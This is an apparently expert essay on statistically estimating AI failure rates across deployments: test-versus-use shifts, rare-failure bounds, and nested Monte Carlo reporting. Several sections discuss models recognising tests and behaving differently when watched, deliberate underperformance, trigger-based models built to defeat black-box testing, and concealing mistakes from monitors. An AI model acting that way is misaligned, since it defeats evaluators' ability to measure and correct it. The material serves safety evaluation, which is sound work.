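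How fast true failure rates change depends on the kind of failure. Williams and colleagues compared the variation within each GPT-5 release with the change from one release to the next. In the median category, the rate varied more within a release than it changed between releases, but in the categories that moved most, the change between releases was larger. These results don't give a clean estimate of ν, because OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models while they were in service, and chance variation in the weekly counts probably added to the spread. They do suggest that an evaluator who watches only for new versions will miss many changes in failure rates.

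Old conversations can still be informative. For three of the GPT-5 models, forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, while forecasts from the much older WildChat conversations were off by 2.44. By that measure, a gap of two or three years reduced accuracy surprisingly little for ordinary chat.

A random walk describes gradual drift but handles sudden changes badly. When a developer replaces the model overnight, the evaluator should add a separate effect for the new version instead of waiting for the monthly average to adjust. If the developer doesn't announce the update, the evaluator may not know to add one. A new tool creates a context that no old conversation contains, which raises the same problem as the voice calls.

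### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

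A model that can tell when it is being tested, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*, doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues measured only the ability, and they note that a change in behaviour could go in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. It might also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills.

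The simplest way to include such a change in a statistical model is to add a shift δ to the log-odds of failure:

ln(θ_use / (1 − θ_use)) = ln(θ_test / (1 − θ_test)) + δ

A positive δ means that the model fails more often in use than in the test. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so a test rate of 2% becomes:

| Shift δ | Odds of failure multiplied by | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
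| −1 | 0.37 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 29% |

Test data contain no information about δ. The probability of seeing 40 failures in 2,000 test conversations depends only on θ_test, so it is the same whether δ is 0 or 3. The evaluator's beliefs about δ should therefore not change after the test.

Suppose the evaluator gives δ a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. For Set A, the 95% range for the failure rate in use is then about 0.3% to 12.9%. Unlimited test conversations would narrow it only to about 0.3% to 12.7%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from δ, and only better arguments or evidence from real use can reduce it.

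When nobody can agree on a distribution for δ, a *sensitivity analysis* is more useful than a single forecast. The evaluator works out how large a shift would change the decision, then considers whether a shift that large is plausible. For example, if an operator will accept a failure rate of up to 5%, a test rate of 2% is good enough as long as δ is below 0.95, meaning the odds of failure in use are no more than 2.6 times the odds in the test.

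### Theoretical limits on black-box testing

A *black-box* evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava works out how wrong such an evaluator can be in the worst case. The proofs concern a model that misbehaves on certain inputs, called triggers, and is indistinguishable from a safe model on all others. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share q of inputs in real use. Harm is measured from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs.

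If the evaluator draws m test inputs at random, no method of estimation can guarantee an expected error below

(qL/4)(1 − ε)^m

When the share of triggers among test inputs is exactly ε, a test of m inputs has a (1 − ε)^m chance of containing none. Suppose triggers make up one test input in 10,000 and one real input in ten, and the model fails on every trigger and on no other input. A test of 2,000 inputs then has an 82% chance of containing no triggers, and the bound is 2 percentage points. The error can be larger than this bound, because an evaluator who has seen no triggers cannot tell a failure rate of 0% from one of 10%, and a guess halfway between is off by 5 points in either case.

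A model's behaviour can differ between testing and use even if the model doesn't recognise tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. An evaluator who suspects such a gap can run more tests. If one test input in 1,000 triggers the different behaviour, 2,996 random inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

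Srivastava proves a second bound for evaluators who choose each input based on earlier answers. Here the triggers are scattered so that no strategy finds them faster than chance. They are also, on average, as rare in real use as in the test, so the guaranteed error is tiny, at most 0.0025 points with the numbers above. The third result allows large errors. It assumes that whoever supplies the real inputs holds a secret key for producing triggers, and that no evaluator with realistic computing power can produce a trigger without the key. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

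These statements are about models built to defeat testing, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. They do rule out the claim that passing enough black-box tests proves a model safe, because a model built to defeat testing can produce the same test results as a safe one.

Srivastava also analyses evaluators who use a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags likely triggers. Suppose the probe catches 90% of triggers and correctly clears 90% of other inputs. To estimate the real failure rate within 5 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 62,000 inputs from real use and the same number from the test. An evaluator who could grade random conversations from real use would need only about 740 for the same guarantee. A probe is therefore most attractive when real inputs are available but the outcomes are hard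 to judge or too dangerous to wait for.

### What changes when a model is told about a test

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) looked for actual changes in behaviour across 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On the score that *EvalDetectBench* uses, 24 of the 37 did better than chance at telling test conversations from real ones. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

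They then gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests, each in several versions, and had an LLM judge decide whether the model complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests as originally written, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Some models changed far more than the average. Compliance rose by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B when the prompt called the situation hypothetical, and fell by 44.3 points in one model under one of the other framings. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a statistically significant change. Repeating identical harmless prompts changed the results by less than a point, so software noise doesn't explain these differences.

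In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B received 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was presented as hypothetical, a shift of −0.5 in the log-odds of refusing. Compliance barely changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%. Ambiguous answers replaced most of the lost refusals, so it is hard to tell how much less safely the model behaved.

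Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in use, but their averages give that conclusion little support. Mentioning a grader and insisting that the situation was real both made the models more careful, the second slightly more so. The log-odds of complying were about 0.09 lower under "real" than under "graded", which would make the test very slightly pessimistic. An experiment on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B found an effect in the same direction. Harmful requests succeeded less often when the researchers pushed the model towards treating its input as real use, and more often, by up to 7.5 points, when they pushed it towards treating its input as a test.

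There is stronger evidence that δ differs between models than that it tends in any one direction. An evaluator with several models should therefore give each its own δ, drawn from a common distribution, without assuming that the distribution has a positive mean. A model's skill at recognising tests is a poor guide to its δ. In this study, the models best at recognising tests changed least when the framing of a harmful request changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). A statement in a prompt is only a stand-in for recognition, because a model may doubt it or respond to it as it would to any other instruction.

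### Making the test resemble real use

If a model cannot tell a test from real use, it cannot treat them differently on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute tried to make a test that was hard to tell from real use when it studied whether AI models would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace that imitates Claude Code as closely as the researchers could make it. They compared three sets of transcripts: the institute's own staff using Claude Code for their work, models doing the same tasks in the simulation, and models facing opportunities for sabotage in the simulation.

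The researchers showed Claude models a transcript from real use beside one from the simulation and asked which was the test. When the tasks were the same, most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models could still easily tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. They often explained their answers by citing the tasks, which were more sensitive than the staff's everyday work.

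Souly and colleagues argue that test results may be distorted less when a model recognises a test from the task itself. If the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, its suspicion affects both rates and δ stays near zero. The argument is sound but hard to check while nobody gives models such tasks in real use. The institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being asked in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. For the Opus preview, the corresponding figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

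The near-chance result on ordinary tasks has its own weakness, because Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real transcripts, whereas each model judged simulated transcripts it had written. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variance in how test-like the transcript seemed, and that all the judges found Claude's writing especially natural. A cleaner comparison would use real and simulated transcripts written by the same model.

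### How large the shift is likely to be

There is a good case that δ is often small. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues, also from 2026, in which adding or removing a model's explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites earlier work in which the effects varied in size and direction between models. A model could also represent a test in other ways, and these could affect its answers even if editing the remarks has little effect.

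Realistic tests can reduce any difference between behaviour under test and behaviour in use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated conversations built from real traffic, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. OpenAI simulated tool responses using material including the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. Another model picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulation had this material, and 11.6% of the time when it did not.

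Monitoring after release measures the shift directly. Suppose the evaluator grades 500 random conversations from real use and finds 20 failures, compared with 40 in 2,000 in the test. The estimated δ is 0.71, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.26. This estimate combines all the differences between the test and real use, including the mix of contexts, the users' adaptation and the passage of time. To find out how much comes from the test conditions, the evaluator can rerun the recorded conversations as a test with the same model. The mix and date of the conversations are then the same, so any remaining difference in failure rates is due to the environment, the model's recognition of it, or both.

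The evaluator can also use comparisons for earlier models as a reasonable starting point for the next one. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For rare failures, a factor of 11 is a shift of about 2.4, so if the errors follow a bell curve, δ has a standard deviation of about 1.2. That is close to the value of 1 that gave the wide range for Set A. Forecasts from recent traffic would justify a smaller value, but one that still allows for an occasional miss as large as the shift of 3 seen with calculator hacking.

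However, monitoring measures only the failures that a judge can see, so a model that conceals its mistakes in use will look as good as it did in the test. Monitoring also needs enough failures to estimate δ. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Such a failure would be too harmful for the operator to wait for the first real case before estimating δ.

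## Estimating rare failures across many deployments

Set B contained 40 failures, which was enough for the evaluator to see that deployment 10 differed from the rest. Operators often worry more about much rarer failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. A test of a few thousand conversations will contain few or none of these.

Suppose an evaluator samples 300 conversations from each of ten deployments and finds three failures, each in a different deployment. If all ten had the same failure rate, three failures would fall in three different deployments 72% of the time. If the true rates followed a beta distribution with τ twice the average rate, this would happen about 29% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the deployments have similar failure rates. The location of a single failure gives no information about τ, because one failure always falls in exactly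 one deployment, whatever the value of τ.

### No failures in 3,000 conversations

Now suppose none of the 3,000 conversations contains a failure. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites warnings from medicine and reliability engineering against treating an unobserved failure as impossible. The usual remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

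If the conversations are independent draws from the whole population, with an average failure rate p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

The *rule of three* is a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of observations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, for side effects that nobody in a trial had. The calculation assumes that every observation has the same chance of failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) calls this a simple approach to tests with no failures.

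The 3,000 conversations came from ten deployments, though. Suppose an unknown share q of all deployments has some configuration, perhaps one tool combined with a long memory, in which failure is certain to show up within 300 conversations. The chance that ten randomly chosen deployments all lack it is (1 − q)¹⁰, and the 95% limit is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The 0.1% figure is an upper limit on the model's failure rate per conversation, assuming each conversation is a separate draw from the population. The 26% figure is an upper limit on the share of deployments with the bad configuration. A million more clean conversations from the same ten deployments would leave the 26% unchanged.

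The evaluator can't convert the share of bad deployments into an average failure rate without knowing how often the bad ones fail. Let r be the failure rate in bad deployments, and suppose the others never fail. A test of 300 conversations in a bad deployment then has probability 1 − (1 − r)³⁰⁰ of finding at least one failure.

| Failure rate in bad deployments | Chance that 300 conversations reveal it | Upper limit on the share of bad deployments | Upper limit on the average failure rate |
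|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 95% | 27% | 0.27% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 26% | 26% |

In every row, the chance of seeing no failures in ten deployments is 5% when the average failure rate is at its limit, so the data don't favor one row over another. The limit is 0.1% only if failures are spread evenly across deployments.

A beta distribution of failure rates gives limits between these extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the chance that n conversations from one deployment are all clean as

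Γ(a + b) Γ(b + n) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + n))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For ten deployments, the evaluator raises this to the tenth power and finds the average rate at which it equals 5%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01 the limit is 0.22%, with the 0.053 of Set B it is 0.58%, and with 0.5 it is 4.7%. Clean data cannot determine which correlation is right, so it has to come from earlier tests or from the analyst's prior.

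This problem arose in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false records in an AI agent's memory. In one condition, the event being measured never occurred in 141 trials, and early drafts gave an upper limit of 2.65% on its rate. But those trials came from only nine configurations. Counting configurations instead of trials raised the limit to about 30%, and allowing for the very unequal numbers of trials per configuration raised it to 42%. The researchers' preset targets were at least ten configurations and a limit of 20% or less. By their formula, though, ten configurations with no events give a limit of 27.8%, and getting below 20% requires 16.

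### What a clean red-team result can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an analysis published in July, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses, a higher harm rate p₁ and a lower one p₀. If n independent prompts produce no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, seeing no harmful outputs across all the prompts gives a ratio of 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds fall by less than a quarter. With these lower rates, a single harmful output among the 520 would raise the odds of the higher rate by a factor of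 only 1.54.

Kaur also calculates the chance of *false certification*, in which a model with a given harm rate passes a test without producing a single harmful output. If the harm rate is 1%, a test needs at least 299 prompts to keep this chance below 5%, and seven of the eight published test suites that Kaur examined have that many. If the rate is 0.1%, a test needs at least 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100.

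For still rarer harms, even a very large test is uninformative. Suppose an evaluator can afford at most 100,000 prompts and wants to compare a possible harm rate with one half as large. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test with no failures cannot halve its odds relative to the lower rate. Kaur concludes that developers should use other kinds of evidence, rather than larger benchmarks, to certify models against such harms, but does not claim that any particular harm is that rare. The threshold depends on the budget and falls as testing gets cheaper.

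All these figures assume approximately independent trials, but conversations grouped by deployment are not independent. Suppose 300 conversations come from ten deployments, 30 from each, and the average failure rate is 1%. If the conversations were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5%. With the same intraclass correlation as in Set B, it is about 17%. If the 1% arises because one deployment in a hundred always fails, it is 90%.

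Kaur discusses the same problem for prompts written from shared templates. As with clustered conversations, the usual correction converts them into an equivalent number of independent prompts. Kaur notes that putting that number into a binomial formula is only approximate, and that a beta-binomial model is better. The difference can be large. In the example with a 17% chance of a clean result, the approximate method gives about 31%.

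Some published results don't show what was counted as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so readers can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is closer to what users experience than the rate per prompt.

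Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than fixed prompts. If a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the harm rates were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones. But a campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer. The 90% figure also has to be estimated, for example by running a campaign against models known to be unsafe.

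### Testing more kinds of deployment

If the evaluator spreads the same 3,000 conversations over 300 deployments, with ten in each, the limits on the average failure rate improve or stay the same in every row of the earlier table:

| Failure rate in bad deployments | Limit with 10 deployments | Limit with 300 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.15% |
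| 100% | 26% | 1.0% |

To rule out a configuration that affects 5% of deployments, the evaluator needs to test 59 deployments and find no failures, provided that each test is long enough to reveal the failure. To rule out one that affects 1%, the evaluator needs 299, the same as the number of Kaur's prompts, because the calculation doesn't change when the trials are deployments instead of prompts.

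These limits rest on the assumption, in place of the missing data, that the tested deployments are a random sample of all deployments. When an evaluator can access only 20 or 30, it may be better to choose them deliberately to cover as many combinations of tools, languages and instructions as possible. The evaluator then has to assume that deployments of the same kind behave alike and that no important kind is missing from the sample. Neither approach provides much evidence about the next model version, which may have flaws that all its copies share.

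### Sampling where failures are suspected

An evaluator with a theory about what causes a failure can run more tests on cases where that cause is present. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this in their simulations of deployment by skewing the sample towards conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the skew.

Suppose 1% of real conversations involve an agent with permission to delete files, and the evaluator suspects that all serious failures occur there. A random sample of 3,000 conversations contains about 30 from this group. If those 30 contain no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% within the group and 0.095% overall. If the evaluator instead draws 2,000 of the 3,000 conversations from this group and finds no serious failures, the limits are 0.15% within the group and 0.0015% overall, over 60 times lower.

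This gain depends on the assumption that failures occur nowhere else. Without it, the evaluator has only 1,000 conversations to represent the other 99% of use, and the overall limit is about 0.3%, three times as high as with a random sample. Keeping a good part of the budget for conversations that nobody suspects of failing is therefore sensible. Williams and colleagues add that neither a larger simulation nor a skewed one will help if a model's new abilities or tools create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

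A similar method works for the model's outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model)

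So an answer that the alteration makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, *importance sampling*, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it assumes that the altered model produces every important kind of harmful answer the original would.

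Repeated sampling made the models look much less safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most probable next word, but 74% of the queries led to at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. Some of that increase could come from errors by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of queries after 10,000 samples each, even if every answer were safe. For any rare failure, the evaluator needs to check the flagged cases by hand or know that the judge's false alarms are rarer than the failure.

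### Measuring milder precursors

Many serious failures have a milder stage that occurs more often. Suppose an agent can delete customer records only after proposing a deletion that nobody asked for. In 3,000 conversations it makes 60 such proposals (2%) and carries out none of them. The overall rate of deletions is

P(deletion) = P(proposal) × P(deletion after a proposal)

With no deletions after 60 proposals, the limit on the second probability is 4.9%. Multiplying by 2% gives 0.1%, the same limit as before, so counting precursors doesn't tighten the limit by itself. But the evaluator can also restart the agent from each proposal, say 50 times. If none of those 3,000 continuations ends in a deletion, and they are independent, the limit on the second probability falls to 0.1% and the overall limit to about 0.002%.

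Grouping is a problem here too, because the 3,000 continuations have only 60 starting points. If nearly 5% of all proposals were of a kind that usually ends in deletion, the evaluator would have a 5% chance of finding none of them among the 60.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) automates a search through milder cases. The researchers set a series of rising thresholds for how extreme a response is, keep the prompts whose responses pass each threshold, and vary those prompts to look for more extreme responses. The probability of passing the last threshold is the product of the probabilities of passing each threshold, given that the response passed the one before. With three thresholds and a 10% probability at each, that is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers used this method to estimate how often 12 models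 produce extremely long responses and how often ten of those models produce extremely repetitive ones.

They generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of words, so, as they point out, the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users will see these responses. Length is also an unusually convenient measure, because a response has to be moderately long before it becomes very long. A data leak may have no gradual scale like this. Measuring precursors works only if severe failures develop out of the milder events being measured, and it would miss a failure that comes without warning.

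### Extrapolating from the highest measured risks

A clean test still contains information about how close the model came to failing. One query may have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and another a 1 in a billion chance, though both answers were safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger deployment:

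1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

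For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 will have a p above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a p above 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for a harmful answer. From 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The main method's accuracy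 is useful for such rare events, but no deployment in the experiments was more than about 1,000 times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would be hard to check.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the forecast assumes the line stays straight well beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of query that will be riskiest in deployment. The paper applies the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, where p is the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

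These conditions are unfavourable, because a 44-prompt test is less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used, and the factors describe each model's worst case. But in a related experiment with one small model, the average forecast was still wrong with larger tests. It was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 and 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

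Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest risks follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a large set of scored prompts, and they acknowledge that a model trained to improve its risk scores may improve them without becoming safer.

Extrapolation also has to account for groups of related queries. Angell and colleagues forecast the highest risk among "unseen" queries quite accurately, but those queries came from a random split of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, so almost every request had paraphrases on both sides of the split. Holding out whole requests would have been a harder test and a better guide to how accurate the forecasts would be for new requests.

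The same applies to deployments. If all the test queries come from ten deployments, the line can at best forecast the riskiest query in those ten. Forecasting the riskiest of a thousand deployments would require measuring the risk of at least a hundred or so, because with only ten, the ten highest scores include every deployment, even the safest. Extrapolating from the ten also can't account for a configuration that none of them has.

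## Reporting the two separately and deciding what to do

An evaluator could calculate from Set B that a new deployment has about a 13% chance of failing in more than 5% of its conversations. That number combines variability with epistemic uncertainty. It would be the same whether the evaluator knew that exactly 13% of deployments exceed 5% or thought the share could be anything from 2% to 30%, averaging 13%. An operator with many deployments would plan differently in the two cases, so a report should show the variability and the epistemic uncertainty separately.

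### A percentile with an interval around it

*Two-dimensional Monte Carlo* keeps the spreads apart by running one simulation inside another. The outer loop represents epistemic uncertainty and the inner loop variability. For Set B, with the beta-binomial model, it works as follows:

1. In the outer loop, draw one plausible population distribution, which means one pair of values for a and b. Pairs that fit the ten counts well come up more often.
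2. In the inner loop, draw 5,000 deployments from that distribution. Record the failure rate that 90% of them do not exceed, which is the 90th percentile.
3. Repeat both steps until there are 1,000 recorded percentiles.
4. Sort the 1,000 values. The middle one is the best estimate, and the middle 900 give a 90% interval.

Step 1 needs a prior. With one that gives equal weight to every doubling of a and every doubling of b, the results are roughly:

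| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate over deployments | 2.1% | 1.0% to 5.2% |
| Rate in the median deployment | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 90th percentile of deployments | 5.4% | 2.7% to 14% |
| Share of deployments with rates above 5% | 11% | 2% to 30% |

The gap between the median deployment and the 90th percentile measures variability, and the widths of the intervals reflect epistemic uncertainty. Nine in ten deployments probably fail in no more than about 5% of conversations, but because only ten were tested, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

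A cluster bootstrap could replace the prior in the outer loop, but about 35% of its draws would leave out deployment 10. The R package mc2d, available on CRAN, already implements this kind of nested simulation, and the analyst labels each input as variability, uncertainty or both.

The two loops are easy to mix up. An appendix to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001) illustrates the method with soil concentrations that vary around a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Both numbers are uncertain, the mean by 0.5 either way. EPA gives a 90% interval for the median concentration of 3.4 to 6.7, but those inputs imply about 4.2 to 5.8. The published interval nearly matches the range of the middle 90% of individual concentrations when the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1. EPA apparently combined the 5th and 95th percentiles from the inner loops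 instead of collecting the median from each one, so its interval describes variability in concentrations rather than uncertainty about the median.

### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and B. John Garrick described this kind of statement in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), before Kaplan devised the two-stage method for machine failure rates. They use "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials, which is a fact about the world, and "probability" for an analyst's degree of confidence. An analyst who is unsure of a frequency should therefore report a *probability of frequency*. For Set B, the evaluator is just under 60% confident (the probability) that more than one deployment in ten (the frequency) has a failure rate above 5%.

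EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) recommends a similar format with three numbers: the risk, the confidence that it is no higher, and the share of the population it covers. For Set B, an evaluator could report with 95% confidence that at least 90% of deployments fail in no more than 14% of conversations. This format suits a regulator who needs a limit. For other readers, it is better to include the best estimate too, because 14% alone makes the typical deployment look far worse than it is.

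### When a simpler analysis is enough

The preface to the same guidance, EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III* (2001), tells assessors to calculate a single-number estimate first, and says that a probabilistic analysis may not be prudent if the result is unlikely to change the decision. EPA (2014) adds that such an analysis has little value when a cautious first estimate already shows negligible risk, or when preventing the exposure would cost less than the analysis. In *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, one of EPA's regional offices does not recommend simulation as the sole or main method, though it considers simulation clearly superior to describing uncertainty and variability only in words.

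This advice covers probabilistic methods in general, and there is little evidence on whether the two-dimensional version is worth the resources it takes. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New EPA White Paper on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* criticizes the agency's 16 case studies for giving no figures on the resources each analysis took.

Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, compared several methods of estimating risk at Lake Hartwell, on the border of Georgia and South Carolina, where people ate fish contaminated with PCBs. For a heavily exposed person, the simple calculation gave a lifetime cancer risk of 3.9 in 1,000, and one-dimensional simulation gave 2.7 in 1,000. A two-dimensional simulation that allowed for uncertainty about how much fish people ate gave a range of 1.8 to 3.3 in 1,000. Simon calls these results similar, and the differences seem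 too small to change a clean-up decision. The results differed more for a typical person, for whom the simple estimate was more than five times the simulated median.

Another method in the comparison assumed that PCB levels fell over the years as clean sediment covered the old. Its estimate of the high-end risk was no more than about 0.7 in 1,000, below the entire interval from the two-dimensional simulation. That interval covered only the uncertainties Simon included in the simulation, which did not include changes in PCB levels over time. The intervals for Set B have the same weakness because they leave out any shift in behaviour between testing and use.

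If an AI evaluator has already fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, the outer loop takes almost no extra computation, because MCMC produces the draws of a and b anyway. Most of the effort goes into explaining the result, so it makes sense to do the analysis whenever the fit exists but to publish the full table only if some plausible decision depends on it.

### Four ways to treat variability

The National Research Council describes when each of its four ways of handling variability tends to succeed, and these conditions apply fairly well to AI systems.

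Ignoring variability works when it is small. EPA's assumption that every adult weighs 70 kg is accurate to within 25% for most adults. For a model, an evaluator should check both the best estimate of the spread and the largest spread consistent with the data. In Set A, some true rates could plausibly be nearly 4%, so an operator can ignore the variability if it tolerates a rate of 5%, but not if it tolerates only 3%.

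Splitting the population works when the stakes are high or separate estimates take little effort to produce. Separate failure rates for deployments with and without account access are defensible if the evaluator chose that division before seeing the results and each group contains several deployments. The second condition rules out a separate rate for Portuguese based on a single deployment.

An average is defensible when only the total matters, as in staffing a complaints desk, or when someone makes many similar decisions and the errors even out. But the Council warns that an average can be more sensitive to the extremes of a distribution than a high percentile, so an average from ten deployments may change a lot when an eleventh is added.

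Planning for the worst case works when the necessary safeguards also suit other deployments and aren't too burdensome. If an agent might delete customer records, requiring a person to confirm each deletion is easy enough to apply everywhere. But removing account access from all deployments because deployment 10 misuses it might make several good products useless. The worst of ten tested deployments is also unlikely to be the worst of a thousand, so the evaluator needs to estimate the tail or make a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

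### Which action fits which spread

Suppose an operator tolerates a failure rate of up to 5%. A new deployment with two failures in its first 20 conversations has a pooled estimate of 6.2%, with a 90% interval from about 1% to 14%. Epistemic uncertainty dominates here, so the sensible response is to test more or, if possible, delay the launch. Another 200 conversations would probably show whether the rate exceeds 5%, and would cost far less than redesigning a product that may be fine. In an example in EPA's appendix, increasing the soil samples from 25 to 50 brought the upper limit for a high-end risk below 1 in 100,000.

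Deployment 10 in Set B needs a different response. Its estimated rate is 10.3%, and the whole 95% interval, from 6.6% to 14.6%, is above the limit. More conversations would make the estimate more precise, but the operator already has enough evidence to act. The operator can restrict what the model does there, warn the customers, or repair the instructions and tools. The other deployments can continue as they are. EPA describes a similar case in which bikers, hikers and picnickers spend very different amounts of time in a contaminated open space. The authorities may decide to focus on protecting the group that spends the most time there.

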